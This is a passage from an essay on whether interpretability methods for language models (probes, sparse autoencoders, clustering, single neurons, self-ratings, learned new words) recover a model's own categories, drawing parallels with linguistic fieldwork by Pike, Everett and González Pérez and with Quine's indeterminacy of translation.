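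Whether something counts as a "nuisance" also depends on the researcher's purpose. If service probes keep responding to food, a researcher who wants to measure service will try to remove the influence of food. But the model might have a single category for satisfied customers that covers both, and the probes' response to food would then be evidence for that category. The similar directions for service and food are consistent with a single category, but also with two separate categories that overlap.

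When linguists use a minimal pair, they rely on a speaker to judge whether the difference matters. Klein's test relies instead on a probe that the researcher built. If the probe's service score doesn't change with the food, the activations contain separate information about service. To find out whether the difference affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change its input or activations and check its output.

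### When a probe's label is a fair comparative concept

Like one of Haspelmath's comparative concepts, a probe's label can be useful for comparing models even if no model shares it. A label used this way should be defined in terms of the texts, not any particular model. Abdelwahab and colleagues' work on ambition is an example. They wrote one definition, made one set of labelled texts and used those texts on seven models. Researchers can use such a set to compare how well probes detect ambition in different models, even if no model groups texts by ambition.

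The probe also has to measure the category as defined. Klein tested this with probes for toxicity in online comments. In the training texts, toxic comments usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people, and other comments usually did not. The most accurate probes had an AUROC of 0.93 or 0.94. But when they compared a harmless comment that mentioned these groups with a toxic one that didn't, they gave the harmless comment the higher score more often than not. The correlation in the training texts was deliberate, and probes trained without it ranked most such pairs correctly.

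Like the Nivkh Dative-Accusative, the lopsided probe has a misleading name. It does not measure toxicity, even for comparing models. It would also be a bad monitor because it would tend to flag harmless comments about Muslims ahead of toxic comments about anyone else.

The measurement must also be comparable across models. If a researcher uses one pair of prompts to rank models by their awareness of being tested, another pair may give a different ranking. A better approach is to use several wordings and report the score for each, along with the definition of the concept and the nuisance variables tested. The researcher could then say that information about toxicity or testing is easier to read from one model than from another.

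## Do methods that start without labels avoid imposing categories?

A probe can find only a category that someone has labelled. Sparse autoencoders and clustering methods need no labels, so they might reveal distinctions that no researcher has thought to test. But each method searches for a particular kind of pattern, which the researcher chooses. Human categories can also be reintroduced when a person or another model names the results.

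### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A researcher first runs a large amount of text through a language model and saves the activations from one layer. The sparse autoencoder then learns to turn each activation into a list of feature values, and to turn that list back into the activation. The list is usually longer than the activation, but most of its values should be zero for any one input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write out the calculation for a common design. Slightly simplified, it is

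a = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

where x is the activation, a is the list of feature values and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each row of W₁ holds the weights for one feature, which work like those of a linear probe. The constants b₁ and b₂ shift the results. Taking the maximum with zero, an operation called ReLU, switches off every feature whose score is negative. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activation.

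The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The first term adds up the squared differences between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second adds up the feature values and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. Researchers also limit the length of the directions in W₂, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions.

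The penalty affects which features training produces. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for praise of a restaurant's service and one for praise of its food, and many reviews gave the activation (3, 4). Separate features for service and food would have values of 3 and 4, totalling 7. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) would need a value of only 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, and the single feature has the lower penalty. Reviews that praised only the food would still need their own feature. But the most prominent feature might be one for satisfied customers, even if later layers used service and food separately, because the loss does not depend on what the model does next.

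The researcher also sets how many features the network can have, which partly determines the number of categories. When more features are available, a broad one can split into several narrow ones.

Researchers have found many features that people can recognize. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script, as well as protein-model features that correlate with binding sites. All of these have names, perhaps partly because a feature nobody can name makes a poor example.

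### Each design can find only certain shapes

Hindupur and colleagues argue that the design of a sparse autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all". They compare three designs by when each allows a feature to be active.

| Design | A feature is active when | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its score is above zero | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | its score is above a threshold | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
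| Top-K | its score is positive and among the k highest | concepts point in different directions, and each needs the same number of features |

A flat boundary rules out some categories. Suppose a model records temperature along a line, with cold at −1, mild at 0 and hot at +1. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a point on this line. One feature can pick out "hot" and another "cold", but any feature that is active for "mild" is also active for hot or cold. Two features can pick out "mild" together, if one is active for everything except cold and the other for everything except hot. But no set of ReLU features that must all be active can pick out "extreme temperatures", because features that are active for both hot and cold are also active for everything in between. Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of these limits. A model could still use a category like "extreme temperatures",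 for example to predict when people will complain about the weather.

Top-K features compete with each other, so their boundaries can be more flexible. However, Top-K activates the same number of features for every input, and concepts differ in how many dimensions they need. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that truth can lie along one direction in a model's activations, while the days of the week need two dimensions.

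Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on artificial data, on partly artificial data made from real activations, and on large natural datasets. The designs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. A new design, SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and for concepts of different dimensions, found some of the missing ones. The researchers don't present SpaDE as a universal solution because they doubt that one exists. They advise matching the design to the way the model arranges its concepts, which is difficult if that arrangement is what a researcher wants to discover.

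### Curves that break into pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 on template sentences that differed mainly in one thing, such as a day, an age, a temperature or a colour. The activations for each concept formed a smooth curve or curved surface, called a manifold. The days of the week formed a loop, and position on the colour surface depended on hue and lightness. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's predictions also changed gradually. This is good evidence that the model uses the position on the curve.

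A sparse autoencoder can rebuild such a curve in two ways. The same small group of features can be active for every day, with values that change from day to day, or the features can divide the curve between them like tiles, with one active around the weekend and another in the middle of the week. On artificial data with known curves, Bhalla and colleagues got the most compact result with about four active features per input. Unrelated curves had to share features when there were fewer, and several overlapping features covered each point when there were many more. Sparse autoencoders for real models produced an untidy mixture of compact groups and tiles.

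The edge of a tile might come from the sparse autoencoder, and training it again from different random weights might put the edge somewhere else. According to Bhalla and colleagues, this helps explain why features differ from one training run to the next, and why changing a single feature often fails to control a model well. A researcher who looked at one tile by itself might call it "weekend" and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model separates the weekend from the working week. A sparse autoencoder can therefore copy the activations accurately and still mislead researchers about where the model's categories begin and end. This would be like mistaking the edges of the colour chips in a stimulus kit for the boundaries of a language's colour words.

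Bhalla and colleagues also tried to group the features that belong to the same curve. They searched for features that were active together unusually often or unusually rarely, since features covering different parts of a curve tend not to be active together. This search found curves they already knew about and some new ones. They consider it the best current option but still unreliable, because some features belong to several curves. The known curves came from concepts that people already put in order, such as days and ages, so that part of the study began with human categories.

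### Clustering the activations

Clustering groups activations that lie close together, so it does not require a concept to have a flat boundary or its own direction. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) applies it to nine versions of language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Tulu families.

For the main analysis, they ran 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia through each model, kept the activations at 100,000 token positions, and scaled them to the same length. For each layer, a program called UMAP reduced every activation to 50 numbers, using a method designed to keep its 30 nearest neighbours close to it. A second program, HDBSCAN, searched for crowded regions with at least 50 tokens. It gave each token a degree of membership in each cluster and treated tokens outside the crowded regions as noise.

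After the clusters were formed, a language model looked at examples from each one and labeled it syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear, so a bad label could not change which tokens were grouped together. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 46% of the clusters were labeled semantic and 45% syntactic, while in Qwen3-8B the figures were 40% and 53%. The labels are still linguists' categories. They are useful for comparing the two models but may not match a division that either model makes.

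Keeping labels out of the first step did not remove every assumption. Specht and colleagues used settings from earlier work on images, and their minimum cluster size excluded any concept found at fewer than 50 of the 100,000 positions. They also scaled the activations to the same length, so they could not find distinctions that depend on length alone. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes encode information that way. Wikipedia also contains little of some kinds of text, such as casual conversation.

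The method assigned a median of only 45% of tokens to clusters, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. Some of the remaining tokens may have nothing in common. Others may belong to categories that have no dense centre or that spread out along a curve. A linguist whose analysis covered 45% of the words in a text would want to examine the rest.

### Naming what the method found

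Even if a method finds the right groups, someone still has to work out what they are. Usually a person or a language model reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. Those examples are often the clearest cases, like the cassette and the cup that made "in" look like a good translation of "kkita". Weaker examples may show that the category is much broader.

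Zhang and colleagues distinguish searching for a concept from interpreting a feature. In their example, a researcher looking for features that cover tigers finds three, but one of them also covers cars. The search has succeeded, but "tiger" is the wrong name for that feature. They treat a concept as a set of examples, so the feature's set of tigers and cars also counts as a concept. People may see it as one category or two, depending on the words they have. An English speaker could likewise say that "kkita" has two unrelated meanings, "in" and "on".

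A wrong label can also make two clusters look more different than they are. Specht and colleagues compared stages of one model's training by pairing clusters with similar members. One pair had the labels "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols". The researchers took such mismatches as a sign that the concepts in that layer had changed during training, but a poor label for either cluster would have produced the same mismatch.

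Machine-written names can make sense, however. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested some with human readers. They wanted a large library of concepts to build into a new model during training. A language model wrote descriptive tags for 44 million pieces of text, and a clustering program grouped the tags by meaning. The researchers removed groups that failed a separate coherence check. The language model then named the remaining groups, and merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts.

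For the human test, the researchers listed words that were unusually common in each concept's texts. For example, a word that appears in 2% of a concept's texts and 0.1% of all texts is 20 times as common as usual. Nine people saw only these lists, for 100 concepts, and had to suggest a name for each list and rate how coherent it was. They rated the words as a recognizable concept 55% of the time, as borderline 27% of the time, and as incoherent 17% of the time.

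In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by a person in the first round | 3.50 |
| Taken from a concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Taken from a nearby subject category | 2.08 |

The language model's names were therefore at least as good as the human ones, and readers could usually tell them from names that belonged elsewhere. The comparison slightly favours the language model, because it had seen the tags while the people had only the word lists. The groups also consisted of tags that were already in human words. A feature from a model's activations might follow a distinction that tags don't describe, and readers could still prefer the most familiar name. The test shows that a name makes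 sense to people, but not that it matches the model's category.

### Are single neurons a better unit?

Another option is to use the parts a model already has. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, which process one token at a time. A neuron calculates a single value from the token's current activation, multiplies its own fixed direction by that value, and adds the result to the activation.

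Many researchers had given up on neurons as a unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) described them as a poor unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons must use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these concepts.

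In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely wrong. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

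The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it changes with how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes neurons mainly by their function in the network, which covers what makes each one active and how later neurons use the result. It also accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

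Two Anthropic studies support part of this case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron was active had not mentioned "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

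Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons in practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is unsurprising because those classifiers learn the researcher's definition of "harmful". But neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Critics have questioned how general the evidence is. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to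 the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was 12% when the group also counted neurons in an expert that is always active. These figures measure how many neurons matter at a time, and the group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that how hard a network is to interpret depends on the texts researchers use.

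A neuron is part of the model's own computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features exist only in the researcher's copy of the activations. A researcher can therefore switch a neuron off and see what happens without first trusting a second network. This makes neurons a sensible place to start looking for model-native concepts, and if Cammarata is right, many of them can be studied one at a time. Doing so still assumes that individual neurons correspond to concepts, but a concept such as the day of the week may depend on many neurons together. Neurons also need names, and "John" may be the right name for what a neuron adds but a poor guide to what activates it.

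### What agreement between methods can show

Different methods sometimes give similar answers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features. They repeated a case study that others had done with features, using neurons instead, and got analogous results. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) looked for small groups of neurons that are active together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups were better for steering than sparse autoencoder features and corresponded to concepts that people can interpret.

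A sparse autoencoder assumes that groups have flat boundaries, while a clustering program assumes that they are crowded regions. If both group the same tokens together, neither assumption alone is likely to explain the grouping. Linguists reason similarly about Arrernte colour words, which look more like a real group because speakers also associate them with each other in a task that doesn't use colour chips.

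But the two methods normally work on the same activations from the same texts. If nearly every review that praises the service also praises the food, both methods may return a single category for satisfied customers. A researcher should therefore repeat them on reviews in which opinions of the service and the food vary independently.

Some agreement between the two methods may not depend on anything the model has learned. Similar texts can produce similar activations even in a network with random weights, so both methods might find the same groups in such a network. Running them on one would show which groups appear only after training.

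Agreement between names is weak evidence, since the same language model may have labelled both sets of results and given quite different groups the same familiar name. Comparing which inputs each method groups together is better. Specht and colleagues' score for comparing models could also be used here. In its simplest form, it takes every pair of items and counts how often two groupings agree on whether the pair belongs together.

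Even this number needs a baseline. Suppose one method sorts by kind, grouping a cherry with a banana and a fire engine with a yellow taxi, while another sorts by colour, grouping the cherry with the fire engine and the banana with the taxi. They have no group in common, yet they agree on two of the six pairs, because both separate the cherry from the taxi and the banana from the fire engine. When there are many small groups, both methods separate most pairs, and this alone can make the score high.

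In a related test, Specht and colleagues measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations overlapped in the clusters they activated, using random English–Mandarin pairs as a baseline. For Qwen3-4B, the average overlap was 0.245 for translations and 0.196 for random pairs. Most of the overlap therefore didn't depend on the sentences being translations of each other.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. A clustering program may miss a category that a sparse autoencoder finds because the category's members are not close together, and two sparse autoencoders may divide the same curve at different points. Discarding every category that only one method finds would be a mistake, since only one of the available methods may be able to find some of the model's own concepts.

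Agreement between the methods is therefore moderate evidence that a grouping exists in the activations, and stronger evidence if they make different assumptions and the result holds on new texts. It does little to show whether the model uses the grouping, which is part of what makes a concept model-native. To test this for the grouping of satisfied customers, a researcher could suppress the sparse autoencoder's feature in one experiment and the corresponding neurons in another. If each change affected the model's predictions about service and food together, even for reviews that praised only one of them, the case for a single category would be much stronger.

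## What can a linguist learn without a shared language?

Methods that start without labels use no human words until someone names the results. Linguists can delay translation in a similar way. In monolingual fieldwork, they learn a language from its speakers without an interpreter or a contact language, so they never ask for the equivalent of an English word. Thomas (2020), in *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, points out that "monolingual" is a loose description, because the work still involves two languages. But the linguist, rather than a bilingual speaker, has to work out how the two languages correspond.

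### Pike's demonstration

Kenneth Pike, who had learned Mixtec this way, turned the first hour of such work into a public demonstration. In *On Planning for a Monolingual Demonstration* (1996), he traces the demonstration to 1936, when he was teaching phonetics at a training camp in Arkansas. A student who also spoke Dutch asked what linguists would do if they had no way to translate, and Pike showed her by starting to analyse Dutch on the spot.

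For later demonstrations, Pike wanted a speaker of a language he did not know, preferably a local one that few outsiders had studied. The speaker waited outside while Pike explained the plan to the audience. Pike brought leaves of different sizes, if possible from the same plant, along with twigs, larger branches, stones of several sizes, fruit, and sometimes flowers of different colours.

Pike lists these props without explaining the choice, but they let a linguist change one property at a time. The first word a speaker gives for a small leaf might mean "leaf", "green" or "small". If the linguist then holds up a large leaf from the same plant, a change in the answer probably has to do with size. Showing one stone and then two tests for number in the same way.

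Thomas describes a session recorded at the University of Michigan in 1977. Pike greeted the speaker in Mixtec, which the speaker did not know. The speaker answered in his own language, and Pike repeated the answer, wrote it on a board in phonetic symbols and put "Hi" beside it as a guess at its meaning. He then held up an object and asked something in Mixtec, presumably what it was called. After the second object he stopped using Mixtec and just held things up expectantly.

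Once he had some nouns, Pike went on to colours, numbers, possessives and adjectives. Then he mimed actions to get sentences such as "I hit you" and "The stick falls". A linguist who has a word for "stick" can look for it in the new sentence, and the rest of the sentence may include the verb.

After 20 minutes, Pike stopped collecting data and gave the audience a provisional analysis of the sounds and basic grammar. The speaker switched to English only after that. The two of them went through the words on the boards to check Pike's guesses, and the speaker revealed that the language was Javanese.

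This last step relies on translation, so it is not available to a linguist who shares no language with the speaker. Daniel Everett, a linguist who studied with Pike, has given similar demonstrations with speakers of Nepali and Hmong. He used Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, instead of Mixtec, which Pike used. According to Thomas, Everett does not systematically check his guesses with the speaker afterwards. Recordings of his sessions therefore show how a linguist forms guesses, but not how many of them are right.

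### When the speaker answers a different question

Pike also describes several failures. He once held up sticks to get the word for "stick", and the speaker replied, "That is something that you kill birds with." Similar replies delayed him for an hour before he got many of the first words. Another time he wanted the sentence "He is walking" and got "He is a good man, isn't he?" Both replies were sensible, since a speaker who is shown something cannot tell whether the linguist wants its name, its use or an opinion of it.

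Another speaker answered Pike's greeting in Mandarin, named household objects in the language she spoke at home, and named things from the market in a trade language. Pike thought at first that she was speaking a tone language, in which pitch distinguishes words, but after the first three words he could find no clear pattern of pitch. While he was explaining to the audience the structure of what he took to be one language, the speaker told his wife, Evelyn, that she had used three. The speaker's answers may all have been correct, but the language changed with the kind of object, so a wider range of props made the problem worse.

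In Australia, a speaker stood silent in front of 1,200 people for about seven minutes. Pike learned later that a man arriving in a village there had to find out who his relatives were before speaking, because talking to the wrong woman would count as incest.

These problems arose before Pike could analyse anything, and better phonetics would not have solved them. A linguist who works without translation still relies on the speaker to understand the task, and has fewer ways to notice a misunderstanding.

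Thomas's more general criticism is that the linguist in the demonstration still looks for one-to-one equivalents of English words, even though nobody speaks English. The linguist holds up a rock to get the word for "rock". For example, Everett repeatedly failed to get the Pirahã words for "left hand" and "right hand". Then, on a walk in the jungle, he heard one man tell another to turn "upriver", although there was no river nearby. Pirahã speakers were giving directions relative to the river instead of the body. Everett could not have learned this by holding up his hands on a stage. Thomas suggests letting the speaker choose which objects go on the table, which might also show how speakers of the language classify natural things.

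### Sapir's paper clips

A linguist cannot ask about every meaning by holding up an object. In 1915, the linguist Edward Sapir worked with Ishi, apparently the last speaker of Southern Yana, a Native American language of California. Ishi knew only a little English, and Sapir complained that Ishi's "sista" could mean either "sister" or "brother". Thomas thinks Sapir was so attached to working through English that he did not look for better methods.

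Sapir asked for the Yana terms for family relationships by arranging paper clips on a table as a family tree, with one colour for males and another for females. The colours separated brothers from sisters where Ishi's English did not. Sapir wrote that the results had "every internal evidence of being correct", presumably because the terms fitted together. Such consistency is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a check against ordinary conversation.

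The family tree recorded only sex, generation and descent, which were etic categories (an outside observer's), so it would not have shown whether a kinship term also depended on something else, such as who had grown up in the same household.

### The case for learning the language

A demonstration lasts about an hour, while Everett lived among the Pirahã for twenty years. In *Monolingual field research*, a chapter first published in 2001, Everett (2012) argues that linguists should work monolingually wherever they can, not only where they have no alternative. He thinks a contact language distorts the data, and that working without one makes a learner deal with sounds, grammar and use together, which can reveal connections between them.

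Some facts emerge only when the linguist learns to speak the language. *Coherent Fieldwork* (Everett, 2004) describes two rare Pirahã sounds, variants of b and g, that speakers do not use in front of outsiders who don't know the language. A linguist working through an interpreter could record for months without hearing either. Hannah Sarvasy, who learned Nungon, a language of Papua New Guinea, discovered from everyday life that speakers change the form of certain words when they call to someone far away.

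Learners also produce plenty of bad sentences by accident, and people correct them. This partly answers linguists who dismiss such discoveries as luck and point out that overheard speech does not show which sentences speakers would reject.

There is less evidence that monolingual work is better overall. *Monolingual fieldwork in and beyond the classroom* describes a course at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which Sarvasy used the method with Logooli, a language of Kenya. In a comparison, the monolingual sessions produced more and better data than translation-based ones, even in the first session. But the paper draws on only two transcripts, and we would expect speakers to produce more of their own language when they aren't spending time on English.

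### Costs and critics

Everett estimates that learning the language adds about six months to a project. During that time, linguists can easily offend their hosts because they do not yet know how to behave. Speakers may simplify their speech for a learner, or repeat the learner's odd phrasing. Thomas also cites cases where communities found an outsider's efforts to learn their language suspicious or unwelcome.

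The critics reject a ban on translation, but few of them object to learning the language. R. M. W. Dixon strongly recommends learning it, but expects fieldworkers to begin in whatever language people in the region share. Claire Bowern suggests recording people who speak only the local language and going over the recordings later with someone bilingual. Some linguists who use the monolingual method have taken the ban very seriously. George Cowan, a missionary linguist in Mexico, pretended throughout his fieldwork not to know Spanish. Everett has called working through another language a "cheat", though he is more flexible in practice.

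Bowern's compromise seems sensible because it keeps translation out of the recording, where it could change what people say, and uses it afterwards, when the linguist can compare the translation with the original.

Dixon also objects to elicitation itself, which means asking speakers for particular words and sentences. He thinks it should play no part in fieldwork, with or without a contact language. This counts against Pike's demonstration, which is almost entirely elicitation. It counts less against Everett's fieldwork, since he also hunted, fished and farmed with the Pirahã and listened to them talk.

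### Evidence from a village in China

González Pérez (2024), in *Enhancing data collection through linguistic competence in a field language*, gives more detailed evidence from a village in Yunnan, in southwestern China, where people speak Phola. Phola has five basic demonstratives (words like "this" and "that"), for things near the speaker, near the listener, uphill, downhill, and across from here. Mandarin has only two. When speakers translated the Phola demonstratives into Mandarin, they chose between these two unsystematically, most often using "that".

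González Pérez learned more by asking simple questions in Phola, such as "Where?" and "Which one?", whenever people mentioned a place or a thing. One woman used the "downhill" words while pointing to the upper floor of a house that was downhill from her but rose above her head. This is good evidence that the words depend on the slope of the land and not on height.

He also tested whether the word for "across" depends on where the listener is looking. He asked a speaker "Which one?" about the same mountaintop three times, first facing a different way from her, then facing the same way, and finally standing behind her, out of her sight. She used the same word each time. By changing his own position, he made a controlled comparison within an ordinary conversation. It was only one exchange, but he had other evidence for his analysis.

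Speaking Phola also helped when a stimulus kit did not work as planned. González Pérez had made 126 videos and pictures to get people to talk about size. In one video, two men tried to reach something high up and only one succeeded. Two speakers watched it, tried to guess where it had been filmed, and then said that one man could not reach, without mentioning height. When González Pérez asked why not, one speaker replied that the man's body was short. When he asked again later, the other said the man was not as tall as González Pérez himself. The question steered them towards height without giving them a word for it.

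The study shows how knowing a language can help, but not how often it does. González Pérez chose the examples from his own fieldwork and did not compare his results with those of someone who had spent the same time working through Mandarin. He leaves the drawbacks of the method to future research. He had used Mandarin on his first trip to collect useful Phola questions, so the work was not strictly monolingual, and he does not argue that it should be. The more useful result may be that he could do all this with low-intermediate Phola, a level he reached about five months after first meeting Phola speakers.

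### Quine's rabbit

Even long monolingual fieldwork can leave the meaning of a word in dispute. Everett claimed that Pirahã has no quantifiers (words such as "all" and "every"), and other linguists disagreed. *Daniel Everett on Pirahã syntax* notes that the two sides' different assumptions about how to devise glosses contributed to the conflict.

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) argued that evidence can never settle some choices between translations. He imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people whom no outsider has ever translated, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit".

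Quine's first premise is that people learn a language entirely from what they can observe others say and do. The only evidence for a translation is therefore how speakers tend to respond to things that everyone can observe. (Researchers who study a language model can look at its activations as well.)

After working out which responses mean yes and no, the linguist can find out when speakers agree to "Gavagai". Suppose they agree in exactly the situations in which English speakers would agree to "Rabbit". Quine claims that other translations fit these situations equally well. "Gavagai" might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to parts of a rabbit that are still attached to it. It might also name one scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit stage, to rabbit parts and to a piece of that scattered object, so the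 linguist cannot tell these meanings apart by pointing.

To use the question "Is this the same gavagai as that?" to tell whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a rabbit stage, a linguist first has to translate the words for "is the same as". A rabbit that hops across a field is still the same rabbit, but it is a different stage. *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that a question one linguist translates as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" could also mean "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" The speaker would say yes to both. Pike's method of varying the number of objects has the same problem, because a linguist could translate "two gavagai" as "parts of two rabbits".

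Quine concludes that linguists could write two complete systems of translation that both fit everything speakers are disposed to say but are not equivalent. He calls this the indeterminacy of translation. The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise, because someone who thinks that speakers' thoughts settle what they mean could accept everything Quine says about the rabbit and still believe that one of the two systems is wrong.

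### Which rivals can further contrasts rule out?

Many other meanings fit the first rabbit, such as "animal", "white" and "food", but they do not always fit the same situations as "rabbit". A linguist can test "white" with a brown rabbit and "animal" with a hen. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, think that people often confuse the problem of ruling out such meanings with Quine's. They show mathematically that a learner can rule them out even if infinitely many meanings seem possible each time.

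In their basic model, the learner keeps only the meanings that have seemed possible on every occasion. If a wrong meaning seems possible with probability a each time, and the occasions are independent, it survives t occasions with probability aᵗ. The average number of wrong meanings left is the sum of these probabilities over all the wrong meanings.

For example, suppose that the most plausible wrong meaning has a 1/√2 chance of seeming possible on any given occasion, the next 1/√3, the next 1/√4, and so on. After one or two occasions, infinitely many wrong meanings remain. After three, the average number left is about 1.6, and after ten it is about 0.04, so the learner has at least a 96% chance of having found the right meaning. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the learner can succeed with a weak ranking, in which even the hundredth wrong meaning seems possible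 about one time in ten.

A rabbit stage is present whenever a rabbit is, so its probability is 1. Because 1ᵗ is always 1, "rabbit stage" is never eliminated as a possible meaning. Blythe and colleagues accept that no number of further examples can rule out such a meaning, so the learner has to treat "rabbit" as more plausible from the start. Quine thought that linguists do this when they assume that speakers are "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits but not for rabbit stages.

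Further examples can correct most of the mistakes that trouble fieldworkers, such as glossing "kkita" as "in". In practice, the greater danger is that the linguist never thinks of the right meaning. Blythe and colleagues first assume that learners consider the right meaning every time they hear a word, and then show that learning can succeed even if they often miss it. But they have to consider it sometimes, and Everett did not think of "upriver" until he heard someone say it.

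## Can a model explain its own categories in human words?

A linguist can put off translation, but a language model already answers in fluent English, so asking it to describe its own categories is like asking a bilingual speaker to translate. Phola speakers lost the difference between their "uphill" and "downhill" words when translating them into Mandarin. A model might likewise use the nearest English word for a distinction that English lacks, so its description could reflect English categories more than its own.

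A bilingual speaker knows both languages, but a model may have no access to the activations a researcher asks about. Even without that access, it can produce a plausible answer because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings.

### Asking for a rating

The simplest approach is to ask the model for a number. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested this on eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations with another model that played the user. After each of the tested model's ten replies in a conversation, the researchers asked it to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. They asked separately about interest, focus and impulsiveness, and left all these questions out of the conversation that followed.

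They also built a probe for each state. For happiness, for example, they took the difference between a model's average activations when it was told to act happy and when it was told to act sad. When they added this direction to the activations, a separate judge model rated the replies as happier, so the probe measured something relevant. They read each probe over the reply that came before the question, and again at the start of the answer.

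The ratings were a poor guide to the model's state before the question. They had a clear positive relationship with the probe's readings in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those 13 the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. When the researchers read the probe after the question, the relationship was clear in 19 combinations, and the probe explained an average of 13.6% of the variation in those.

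The question itself shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so the mention of feelings did not cause the shift.

The models did use some of this information. Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, although in the two smallest Llama models random directions sometimes had as large an effect. But the rating was most strongly related to the probe for the state being rated in only 9 combinations. Larger models did no better on this measure, though even the largest was small by current standards.

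The researchers chose the four states, and a model might group them differently, for example by having a single state that mixes happiness with interest. Poor agreement between its ratings and separate probes would then partly reflect that grouping. However, the four ratings tended to rise and fall together, while the probe scores did not, so the models may just have tended to give higher or lower numbers in general at certain points.

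### Teaching the model a new word

A rating question starts from a human word such as "happy". In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model a new word, trained it on examples, and asked the model what the word meant. This applied an earlier proposal by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim to invent words for talking with machines.

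The researchers used Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. A model stores an embedding for each token, which is the list of numbers it starts from when it processes that token. The researchers added one new token to serve as a new word. They then had a stronger model write answers to 700 questions, all with a certain property, such as being one sentence long. Each training prompt was a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make answers with the property more probable. None of the examples explained the word.

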